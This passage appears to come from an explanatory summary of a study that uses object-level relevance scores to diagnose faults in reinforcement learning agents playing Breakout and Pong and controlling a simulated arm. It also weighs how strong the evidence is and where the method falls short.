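where $N$ is the number of observations and $K$ is a set of units in the last hidden layer that together carry at least 90% of the relevance. $R_k$ is the relevance of unit $k$ to the output, and $R_j^{(k)}$ is the part of that unit's relevance that falls on object $j$. For example, suppose that two units have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4. If the ball receives half of the first unit's relevance and a quarter of the second's, it scores $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.4$.

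The researchers repeated their key analyses with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method. The problems they diagnosed included the weakness to recoloured bricks described earlier.

In Breakout, agents trained with each of the four learning algorithms first shifted importance from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle. This happened before their results noticeably improved, so a developer might use it as an early sign of learning. DQN agents shifted importance back to the bricks early, at about the time their game scores levelled off near 200, while agents trained with the other algorithms reached about 400.

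#### An unrewarded ball

A second experiment tested whether the profiles could reveal unintended effects of a reward. It used two versions of Pong with a second ball, which earned a reward when returned in only one of them. In the version where the second ball earned nothing, agents gave most importance to the rewarded ball but still gave some to the unrewarded one. In the other version, importance shifted to the second ball. The three alternative methods also linked importance to the rewards.

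The researchers then gave 20 trained agents from each version 100 trials in which they could play only one of the balls. The agents most often chose the ball with the higher importance score, and swapping the balls' colours did not change their preferences. Agents trained with the useless ball still played it sometimes, which a developer might not suspect from their normal scores.

The comparison between versions is weaker evidence for the profiles than it seems, because the rewards could have shaped both the importance scores and the choices. A stronger test would check whether, within one version, agents that gave more importance to the useless ball also played it more often.

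#### Buttons that move

The diagnosis was less certain for the simulated arm. The researchers suspected that agents trained with fixed buttons had memorised where the buttons were. The buttons were more important for agents trained with moving ones (p = 0.009), which supports this suspicion. But those agents also performed far worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4, so the two groups differed in more than what they relied on. Moving the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones would test the diagnosis directly.

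The method also requires someone to label the objects in advance. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to score relationships such as distance or speed, which can matter more than any single object.

The experiments had no human participants, so they do not show whether other developers would find the same faults or find them faster than with ordinary testing. Researchers could test this by giving developers agents with known faults and showing the profiles to only half of the developers.
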